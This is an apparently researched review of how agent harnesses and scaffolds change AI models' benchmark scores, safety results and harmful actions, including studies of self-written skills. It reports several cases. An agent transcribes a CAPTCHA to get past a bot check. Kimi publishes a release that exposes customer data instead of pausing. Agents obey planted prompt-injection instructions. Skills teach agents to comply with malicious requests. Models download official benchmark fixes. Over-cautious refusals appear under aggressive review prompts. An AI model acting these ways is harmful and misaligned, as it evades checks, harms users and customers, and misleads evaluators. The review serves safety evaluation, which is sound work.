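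Developers also adapt harnesses to models. For example, some models can reliably specify the exact lines to replace in a file, while others do better if they write out the whole file. Aider, one of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has thirteen edit formats. In OpenHands, Kimi kept calling the editing tool without including the new text, and the harness ended 48 of Kimi's runs for repeating this mistake. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

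Prompts need similar adjustment, and a model may look stronger in a comparison partly because someone spent more time adjusting its prompts. Starace says that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in a study and gave the others less attention.

However, a company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks that Li, Zhou and colleagues used, but did better with OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. Astra didn't score highest with Codex on any of the three. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

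### Whether a minimal harness is enough

Mini-SWE-Agent's high self-reported score on SWE-bench Verified suggests that a capable model needs only a minimal harness. Liu and Han's independent runs support this for software repair. With Opus 5.5, Mini-SWE-Agent solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 and OpenCode solved 38. Liu and Han also cite a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model. Token use nearly doubled across the releases, with no significant improvement.

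Supporters of minimal harnesses expect this to become more common as models improve. Anthropic's engineers removed parts of their harness when newer models no longer needed them, and Astra did best on Terminal-Bench 4 in Pi, which offers only four tools.

But the harness doesn't always matter less as models improve. Opus gained most from structure on Starace's harder questions, and only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode on ProgramBench. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses when 80% of the marks counted as a pass (a correlation of −0.73), but not when a pass required full marks (+0.16). A strong model may do most of a task in any harness but still depend on the harness to finish it.

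Small models can need much more help from the harness. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that a model with about two billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, scored 0.82 out of 1 in the researchers' own harness and 0.27 in the best of three others. The researchers also wrote the tasks, so independent tests may show a smaller gap. Their harness checks the files and doesn't let the agent finish if the checks fail. Turning off five of its six interventions at the end of a task lowered the score by 0.15. Putting the same instruction in the prompt didn't make up the difference, so for these models, written instructions could not replace code that checks the work.

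Task scores also leave out much of what a large harness is for, and can reward behaviour that a company would want to prevent. In one of the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. In Pi and DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there and scored zero. openJiuwen automatically prompted Astra to continue, so Astra transcribed the audio version of the check, got through and received full marks.

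The evidence therefore supports using a small harness for a strong model doing familiar repairs in an isolated test environment, but not removing controls from an agent that works on a company's real systems. For harder or less familiar work, a few well-chosen features seem to matter more than the harness's size. The Provider Adapter, for example, raised Astra's score by changing how the model retained information about its work, rather than by adding subagents.

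### Reporting the harness with the score

A reader who doesn't know which harness was used can't tell what produced a score. Zhang and colleagues, in a position paper that Wang and Huang cite, argue that disclosing the harness should be mandatory. The name alone isn't enough, because popular harnesses are updated more than twice a day and settings can change the result. A useful report would also give the version, the reasoning effort, the limits on time and output, and how the harness handles a full context window.

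A report of a benchmark score should describe how the evaluators connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Network access also matters. In 71% of their own early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model downloaded the official fix from GitHub, so they discarded those results and blocked internet access.

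Liu and Han ask researchers to publish a repeat run beside every comparison of harnesses, because disclosure can't show how much of a difference is due to chance. Starace recommends trying at least one other scaffold to see whether a headline score depends heavily on the first. Both practices add to the cost of testing, but running a small set of tasks several times may be more informative than running a large set once.

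ARC Prize now plans to label Standard and Provider Adapter results separately. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 99.9% with high reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817. With the harness labeled, readers can see that this score isn't comparable with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved in the Standard harness.

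## How the harness changes a model's measured safety

AI companies often measure a model's safety by sending it test questions directly and grading its answers. Customers then run the same model inside a harness, so the test score is useful to them only if it also applies to the model in that harness.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with 60,112 graded answers from six models, in the versions available in February 2026. He preregistered the main study and used four kinds of safety question:

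- BBQ, which tests for social bias
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions
- a sycophancy test, in which the user states an opinion and the model can agree to please them
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, the loop that Starace also tested, whose only tools here were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text. In the second, another call to the same model criticised the answer, and the model could then revise it once. The third was map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into smaller ones, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the results.

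The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance that differences under 2 percentage points were too small to matter. With map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

| Model | Safe when asked directly | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
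|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Some models' scores changed much more than the averages, and in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's share of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama's from 11.0% to 29.8%, while the average over the five models with valid results rose by only 0.4 points.

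Gringras built his testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Without Opus, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main result doesn't depend on Opus.

### How splitting a question can lose the safe answer

Gringras gives the answer choices from one BBQ question: Robert, Margaret and "Not answerable". Suppose the passage describes Robert and Margaret starting to use a new computer system, and the question is which of them found it hard to learn. Nothing in the passage shows who did, so the safe answer is "Not answerable".

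1. Asked directly, the model receives the passage, the question and all three choices, and can pick "Not answerable".
2. In map-reduce, the first call splits the task into two questions, one about what the passage contains and one about who found the system hard to learn.
3. The worker that gets the second question doesn't receive the list of choices. It has no reminder that "Not answerable" is acceptable, and it may guess Margaret.
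4. The final call receives the original question and all the choices, but also a worker's confident answer that it was Margaret, and may choose her.

Gringras traced 723 calls in map-reduce runs to see which steps received the choices. The choices appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five inputs at any worker position.

On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, he then gave the answer choices back to every worker, with an instruction to consider them. Opus's safe answers rose from 157 to 186, close to the 189 it gave when asked directly. The change recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama. Some of the improvement may have come from the instruction, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the loss the missing choices caused.

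A smaller comparison supports the same explanation. LangChain's version of map-reduce also gives the workers the original question. On the same 50 questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 points with Gringras's. Dividing up a task seems to do much less harm if every worker can still see the whole task.

### The wording inside a scaffold

Each scaffold comes with its own prompts, so Gringras's estimates reflect the combined effect of its structure and wording. He can't tell from them what effect map-reduce would have with different instructions.

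Another of his experiments shows how much the wording of review instructions can matter. Models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions through chains of four calls that differed only in those instructions. With minimal instructions, all six models' BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of their accuracy when answering directly. With an aggressive instruction to look for bias, BBQ accuracy fell for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

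The models had become too cautious. When the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. A model looking hard for bias may answer "Not answerable" even when the passage makes clear that Margaret had the trouble. But an equally aggressive instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six models, by up to 18.7 points. Developers therefore can't predict the effect of adding a reviewing step from the number of model calls or how they connect.

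### Multiple choice and free answers

Because of the missing choices, Gringras tested whether the format of a question changes a safety score even without map-reduce. He wrote each of 220 questions in two forms, one with answer choices and one open-ended. Five models answered both forms, directly and through a scaffold in which three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers.

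| Test | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scaffold hardly changed the results. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without the scaffold. With free answers, 843 were safe or correct without the scaffold and 837 with it. Gringras concludes that, on average, how an evaluator measures safety matters more than the scaffold.

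This experiment shows only that format matters more than a scaffold that keeps the question intact. Its scaffold gave every worker the complete question, and failing to do so is probably much of what lowered scores in the main study. A scaffold that loses part of the question can matter as much as format. In the main study, map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points, about as much as the largest format difference, and DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four set-ups.

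Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the main study and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This is only weak evidence that scaffolds are unimportant. The benchmarks were bound to produce different scores because they differ in difficulty and in what counts as safe. Also, a scaffold that helps one model and harms another has little effect on average.

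The format differences are uncertain too, because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, and a lenient grader could account for part of the gap. Even so, the format can change which model looks better. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus with multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but worse with open-ended answers (60.0% to 75.0%).

### Harmful answers from science agents

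None of the tools in Gringras's study could do any damage, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. His results are about answers to questionnaires. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) also graded written answers, but they used harnesses that scientists designed for research in chemistry, biology and drug discovery. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside five of these harnesses.

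When the requests involved no trickery, GPT-5.2 without a harness gave a harmful answer to 2% of them. The rate was 24% in the Biomni harness and 72% in DrugAgent, but it didn't rise in a third harness, STELLA. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study, did no worse in any harness than without one.

Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's earlier replies, succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the harnesses. For GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. However, a harness called CACTUS cut the rate for GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

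Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness weakens refusals. They ran the adaptive attacks only once. GPT-5.5 did all the grading, so the figures don't show how many answers would work in a laboratory. But the refusal rate measured on the bare model was a poor guide to how often these agents refused.

### Harmful actions

An agent could pass every safety questionnaire and still delete a database. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) therefore distinguishes model safety, which evaluators judge from responses, from agent safety, which is a property of a model in a particular harness and environment. Two studies from 2026 vary the harness and measure the agent's harmful actions.

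*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 212 programming tasks that each contain a trap. In one kind of trap, installing a software package secretly sends passwords to an outside server. The agent's record may show only a successful installation, so the researchers' program checks whether the passwords reached the server.

An incompetent agent may look safe because it fails before it reaches the trap. Each task therefore has a harmless version, and the researchers counted a task only if the agent completed that version in all four attempts. They counted the agent as harmful on a task if it caused harm in at least one of four attempts, which gives higher harm rates than a single attempt would. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

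| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not tested | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | not tested | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | not tested | 56.5% | 57.4% |
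| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |

GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the matching harmless tasks in both. Kimi K3's rate of harm varied by only about 7 points between harnesses.

The system prompt may be one cause. Codex's includes the instruction to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while those of Mini-SWE-Agent and Pi do not. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi to publish a software release and let anyone download internal support files without logging in. Kimi recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the harness's settings ruled out asking for confirmation and published the release, although in another run with the same instructions it stopped.

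These records show that such an instruction can affect a decision, but they don't show that it explains the whole pattern. Qwen3.8-Max did the most harm in Claude Code, not Codex. To isolate the cause, someone would have to run Codex with and without the instruction.

Feng and colleagues turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and sandbox in Codex. The table therefore compares the harnesses' prompts, tools and handling of context, without the code that normally limits an agent. Customers who keep those protections on should see less harm, though the researchers didn't measure how much less.

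Another of their examples shows why those limits matter. An agent suspected that a program bundled with a skill was malicious, so it tried the program on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". Nothing confined the program to that folder, so it could still write anywhere the agent could, and it left ten junk files in the real project.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant harnesses on 128 ordinary jobs, such as setting up a connection or installing a plugin. In each job, the material the agent had to read contained a planted harmful instruction. The table shows how often the agent followed the planted instruction, for the four models that ran in all three harnesses.

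| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as likely to obey the planted instruction in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In one job, it released new login credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the matching request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where a piece of text came from and who authorised it, but say that single runs can't prove this. GPT-5.4 judged the runs and agreed with automatic checks in 89.7% of a sample, so small differences in the table may be errors, but large ones are unlikely to be.

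Models often failed to avoid a danger they had recognised. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of its runs, yet the attack succeeded in more than half of them. Kimi's release of the support files is another example.

### Whether the model or the harness matters more

*SafeAgentBench* (2024), a study of 750 tasks for simulated household robots, found that better models planned better but were hardly any more aware of danger. Gringras cites the study as evidence that an agent's architecture affects safety more than its model does, but the finding doesn't by itself show that.

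The result is also out of date, at least for programming. In tests by Feng and colleagues, replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 in Claude Code cut the share of tasks with harm from 52.8% to 20.9%. *ActBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, reports that changing the model affected harm more than changing the harness did. With the same model, attacks succeeded in at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every harness.

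Qwen3.5-4B did harm on at least 89% of tasks in all five programming harnesses. A model that gives in this easily leaves little room for the harness's prompts and tools to make a difference. But switching GLM-5.3 from Codex to Mini-SWE-Agent reduced harm more than upgrading the model from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 did. So neither the model nor the harness is always the more important choice.

### Searching for a safer harness

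If a harness can make a model less safe by accident, a developer might be able to design one that makes it safer. Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder automates the search for harness designs with an evolutionary method, which creates variations on a design, tests them, and builds the next round from the best. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, AgentBreeder keeps a varied population of designs and can select for capability and safety together.

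Gringras reports that the search achieved a "79.4% safety uplift" but gives no starting point. If the figure is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 90%. The result doesn't show that systems with several agents are safer in general. Gringras's own simple version, in which a critic was instructed to look for unsafe answers, left the average almost unchanged.

A search like this can easily reward a harness for blocking every action, since such a harness never does any harm. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search that rejects safety gains that come from completing fewer tasks. The search then develops new attacks against the remaining harnesses and uses the weaknesses those attacks expose to improve the next round.

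A harness may also fit one test too closely, for instance by memorising the test's file names. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) checks for this by running its harnesses on a different benchmark, and concludes that they had learned more general rules. It creates a separate harness for each model and type of work, which makes sense given how differently Opus and Llama responded to map-reduce.

*SHE* (2026) instead develops a safety harness with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and tests whether the improvements carry over to other models. GPT-5.5 both proposes the changes to the harness and judges the runs on the main benchmark, so the search could favor changes that win GPT-5.5's approval over changes that improve safety. An unsafe run would be less likely to pass checks like those of Feng and colleagues, which test for the damage itself.

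### What safety reports should include

Gringras says model cards, the reports companies publish about a model's tests, base their scores for bias, truthfulness and similar properties on direct questions. He notes that leading companies already use scaffolds to test for dangerous capabilities, and wants them to use scaffolds for these ordinary safety tests too. He also recommends publishing multiple-choice and free-answer results together, and testing any model meant for agents in at least one scaffold that splits up tasks.

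Publishing both formats would take little effort and prevent misleading rankings. The case for a compulsory map-reduce test is weaker, because a company whose product never splits questions this way would learn more from testing the harness it sells. If the product does use subagents, the company should trace which safety instructions and parts of the user's request reach each one.

A single overall safety score would be a poor summary. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would distinguish between models at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. A table with a row for each kind of risk and a column for each harness would be longer, but a customer could find the combination they plan to use.

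Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the way the harness coordinates them changes, and always testing the bare model for comparison. Popular harnesses change too often for a company to repeat every test each time, but it could run a small set of action tests on each release and the full set after major changes.

For agents that can act, a company should run safety tests once with the permission checks off and once with the settings customers normally get. The first run shows what the agent does when only its training and instructions restrain it. The second shows how much harm gets past the product's protections. The company should also report how many harmless tasks the agent completes in each run, so that readers can tell a safer agent from one that does less.

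Evaluators also need to read some of the raw answers. Gringras found a 48-point gap between two commercial frameworks on factual questions, but his grading program had mistaken the "I" in answers such as "I can determine that..." for the letter of a multiple-choice option. Correcting the error reduced the gap to 15 points.

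## Agents that write their own skills, from Voyager to Hermes

People wrote most of the skills described so far, but an agent can also write its own. An early example is Voyager, a 2023 research agent that played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. Voyager's skills were working programs. Jiang and colleagues include it in their survey of agent skills, and its loop had four steps:

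1. A curriculum proposed a new task, and the tasks became more complex over time.
2. The model wrote a program for the task, ran it in the game and checked whether it had worked.
3. If the task was new and the program succeeded, Voyager saved the program in its skill library.
4. On later tasks, it retrieved relevant programs and used them as parts of new ones.

A saved program for mining iron, for example, could become one step in a program for making an iron pickaxe. In tests without the library, Voyager's progress tended to level off in the later stages, when tasks depend more on earlier ones.

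Minecraft makes this kind of learning easy to check, because at the end of the task the agent either has a pickaxe or doesn't. An agent that drafts contracts or runs a shop rarely gets such a clear result, so it's harder to know which lessons to save.

### How Hermes writes a skill

Hermes writes skills from a user's everyday work. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe its loop:

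1. **Trigger.** The harness counts the steps in which the agent uses tools. By default, it starts a review after ten such steps without a change to any skill, once the agent has given its final answer.
2. **Review.** A second agent goes over the work in the background for up to 16 steps. It can use only the tools for memory and skills, and it can't write into the user's conversation.
3. **Writing.** The reviewer's prompt tells it to correct the skill already in use if possible, or else a broader existing skill. It should create a new skill only as a last resort, and leave out one-off details and failures caused by a particular computer. The harness makes it open a skill before changing it, and blocks changes to skills that came with Hermes or that the user has pinned.
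4. **Reuse.** In later sessions, the skill appears in the main agent's list like any other.
5. **Maintenance.** A separate program, the curator, marks skills as stale after 30 days and archives them after 90. A user can also turn on a model that merges related skills.

A review requires a final answer but not a successful job, so an agent that does a job badly and reports success can save its mistake as a skill. The curator won't catch this, because it sees the list of skills but not the conversations they came from.

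In *MerchantBench* (2026), which has agents run an online shop, Hermes created 18 skills across 17 of 24 runs and reused all but one, though frequent reuse doesn't show that a skill helped. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one skill in each of its three runs and revised it between 7 and 15 times, while Claude Opus 4.8 never wrote any. Some skills contained rules that the agent had revised and supported with evidence, and others were disorganised notes with duplicates.

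*PAST-Bench* (2026) gives better evidence of a benefit. It compared Hermes with and without the material the agent retains from earlier work, and found that retention raised the overall score by 0.13, to 0.66. The gain varied by about 0.04 across three runs. The comparison covers everything Hermes retains, so it doesn't show how much the skills contributed. Adding five more learning mechanisms raised the gain only to 0.15, a difference well within the variation between runs.

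### Gemini CLI's inbox and Codex's memories

Gemini CLI adds a lesson to its skills only after the user approves it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, a subagent reads records of finished sessions and writes its proposals as patch files, which specify the lines to add or remove. The proposals stay in an inbox until the user reviews and applies them with the `/memory` command.

Gemini CLI can also save facts without going through the inbox, because its main agent can write them into `GEMINI.md` or a private `MEMORY.md` with its ordinary editing tools. The session's approval mode determines whether the user has to approve those edits, and one mode accepts all edits automatically.

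Codex maintains memories instead of skills, without asking the user. A model extracts useful facts from each recent session, and the harness removes passwords and other secrets. A subagent then combines these facts into a set of files, working from a list of what has changed. The subagent runs in a sandbox with no network access, can write only to local files and can't request approval for anything else. Codex adds the memories to later sessions, ranks them by how often it uses them and tracks which ones the agent cites.

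| Harness | Who writes | Who reviews the change before it takes effect | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | A background agent | Nobody | The curator's archiving |
| Gemini CLI | A subagent | The user | The user can reject a proposal before it applies |
| Codex | A model extracts facts and a subagent combines them | The subagent, from a list of changes | Git keeps a baseline to compare with or return to |

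None of these arrangements tests whether a lesson is correct. Codex's sandbox stops the subagent from leaking data, but a false memory can still reach the next session. A user reading Gemini CLI's inbox may recognise a wrong fact about the project, but they will find it harder to predict how a new procedure will affect later work.

### Revising the harness from recorded runs

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) does test its changes. It rewrites a whole harness, including its tools and code, while the model stays the same. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness whose only tool ran terminal commands. They improved it over ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which took about 32 hours, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

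In each round, the agent attempts every task at least twice. A second agent reads the records and reports why each attempt succeeded or failed. A third agent then edits the harness. For every edit, it must name the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. After the next set of attempts, the system compares the results with these predictions and undoes edits that failed.

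The agent that edits the harness can't change the scoring program, the model or the amount of reasoning the model may use. Otherwise, it could raise the score by turning off the checks. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of similar methods, also stops the editing agent from changing the environment the tasks run in.

AHE raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. Codex was slightly ahead on the 30 hardest tasks (56.7% to 53.3%). To find out which changes mattered, Lin and colleagues added parts of the final harness, one at a time, to the original.

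| Harness | Tasks solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | |
| With the new long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| With everything | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Middleware is code that runs around the model's calls. Here it included a hook that made the agent check its work once before finishing. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts prompted the same final check, so the agent wasted turns repeating it.

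They conclude that factual structure helps and general advice in prose doesn't. That is only partly right, because the most useful part, the memory, was 12 written lessons. The system prompt contained 79 lines of general working rules, so the better explanation may be that specific lessons help more than general rules. The smaller differences are also weak evidence, because a change of 2.2 or 2.3 points is about two tasks out of 89.

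Another weakness of the main result is that Lin and colleagues improved and tested the harness on the same tasks. Three models from other companies also gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points with it, which shows that it can help models other than GPT-5.4, but they attempted the same 89 tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) adds that AHE includes an agent that looks for ideas in outside sources and can import harnesses others have already tuned for the benchmark. Lin and colleagues say this agent only contributed a few initial skills, which later rounds could remove.

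SWE-bench Verified is a better test of whether the lessons apply elsewhere, because AHE made no changes based on that benchmark's tasks. The improved harness solved 75.6% of them and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500, but the improved one used 12% fewer tokens. Barbaste and colleagues give AHE's score on this benchmark as 71.9%, but that number is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores on SWE-bench Verified can also overstate ability, since Liu and Han found that models with internet access often downloaded the official fixes. AHE therefore made the harness much better at the tasks it practised on, but on other software repairs the main gain was a small reduction in token use.

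### Why some self-written skills help and others hurt

In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. They lost an average of 1.3 points in the February edition, which Jiang and colleagues cite, and the three agents in the later edition lost 8.1 to 11.5 points. In both editions, the agents had to write the skill before solving the task, so they had no results to learn from, and nobody tested the skill before an agent relied on it. By contrast, AHE's editing agent knew which attempts had failed and why, and the next round tested every edit. Voyager also wrote the program first, but saved it only if it worked.

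Hermes has some of these advantages. Its reviewer works from a completed job, so it can record a command that turned out to be necessary or a file format that caused trouble. But it may have no information about whether the user was satisfied, and no test follows the review.

Learning from results doesn't guarantee an improvement. Lin and colleagues also tested ACE, a method that turns experience into written advice for the model. After learning from the same starting harness and tasks as AHE, it solved 68.9% of Terminal-Bench 2 and 74.6% of SWE-bench Verified, both slightly less than the original harness. It also used 29% more tokens on SWE-bench Verified. Mao and colleagues tried 21 combinations of harness and skill-writing method, and the agents completed a larger number of ordinary tasks in 15 of them.

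These studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether timing, feedback or testing matters most. AHE's predictions do show why testing is necessary. Its editing agent correctly predicted about half of the tasks its changes would fix, but only 11% of the tasks they would break. If AHE had adopted every edit that came with a convincing explanation, it would have kept many harmful ones.

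### How an unsafe shortcut becomes a habit

Testing whether a procedure works may not reveal that it is unsafe. Mao and colleagues give the example of a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments. A user asks Claude Code to write one that sends the project's private settings to an outside server, and to save it as the team's standard. The agent turns the procedure into a skill. Much later, in another session, someone sets up a fresh copy of the project and asks only for the usual Git hooks. The agent follows its skill and installs a script that leaks the settings.

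The researchers built 25 task sequences to measure this risk. Each sequence alternated between malicious and ordinary tasks and ended with three ordinary tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the skills, so only a skill could carry harm from one task to the next. They used Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7.

Agents wrote unsafe skills under all 21 combinations of harness and method, and caused harm in the final session under 15 of them. On average, 13.1% of the final tasks led to harm. These agents had received nine malicious tasks out of 21, far more than most users would give them. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with ordinary ones, the average harm rate fell to 1.5%.

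Agents may also learn unsafe habits without any malicious tasks. In a separate test of two combinations, including Hermes with its own loop, Mao and colleagues report a harm rate of 16% before any malicious tasks, rising to 35.3% after three. The 16% figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 1.5%, so it's unclear how safe ordinary experience is.

The harm a method causes also depends on what it counts as failure. EvoSkill, one of the methods in the study, writes skills to correct failures. In this experiment, refusing a malicious request counted as a failure, so EvoSkill learned from refusals how to comply next time. It caused harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks across the four harnesses. A product that learns from user satisfaction could make the same mistake, because users are rarely satisfied when an agent refuses their requests.

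An earlier study found a different kind of safety loss. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent write down useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it for harmful programs with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any strategies to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent used one 2025 model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and newer models may be less affected. Nothing in the agent's experience was malicious, so checking the source of each strategy wouldn't have prevented the loss.

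Shao and colleagues also show how a reasonable lesson can become a bad rule. In one scenario, a customer-service agent whose records link past refunds to good ratings starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. The researchers wrote 40 such histories for sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the successful pattern against the interests of the customer or company in more than 60% of cases. The histories were designed to elicit this mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

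Skills that contain programs can also introduce security weaknesses. When Shao and colleagues let agents create and reuse tools, the tools had potential security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases. A weakness can do more damage in a skill library than in a program that an agent uses once and discards, because it can affect every later job that uses the skill.

### Review, version histories and tests

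The simplest remedy is to ask the user to approve each new skill. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade that proposes skills after a session and changes them only if the user confirms. The evaluation covers the whole harness and doesn't test whether the user's confirmation catches bad skills.

Human review may not catch enough unsafe skills, because people approve most permission requests and an unsafe skill may look normal. Mao and colleagues had a model rate how legitimate the unsafe steps in OpenClaw's skills would look to a reviewer, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. But skill proposals are rarer than permission requests, and the user can read them when the work is finished. A reviewer should look especially for steps that send data, delete files or skip an approval.

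A version history helps after someone has noticed the damage. AHE records every edit separately, so it can undo one without losing the rest. Undoing a single edit is harder in a skill that an agent has revised many times. Mao and colleagues found that an unsafe step survived later ordinary experience while the agent improved the text around it. Restoring the version from before the mistake would also discard those improvements.

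Tests can catch a bad lesson before it reaches real work. According to *EvoAgent*, AutoRefine accepts a new rule or skill only after AutoRefine has reproduced the earlier failures, confirmed that the change fixes them and checked that nothing else has broken. AHE adopts an edit first and reverses it later if the results are bad. AHE's approach is fine for benchmark tasks, which the agent can repeat, but not for an agent that sends emails to customers.

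The tests also have to measure harm. A Git hook may do its normal job perfectly while leaking private settings, so a test of that job would pass it. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve to address this. When an agent writes a skill, a reviewing model marks the unsafe passages, and a second model may delete or narrow them but can't add text. If a later task causes harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent had retrieved, and eventually retires the skills involved. The researchers compared SafeEvolve with other protections in OpenClaw.

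| Protection | Final tasks that led to harm | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's process, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with tests of usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it isn't clearly the best choice. SecureClaw, an existing product that applies fixed security rules, allowed only about one more harmful run in 150 and completed many more tasks. Retiring skills was a large part of why SafeEvolve completed fewer. Without that step, it completed 60.7% of tasks instead of 40.7%, while harm rose only to 5.3%. A company could therefore start by removing unsafe passages and retire only the skills that cause serious harm.

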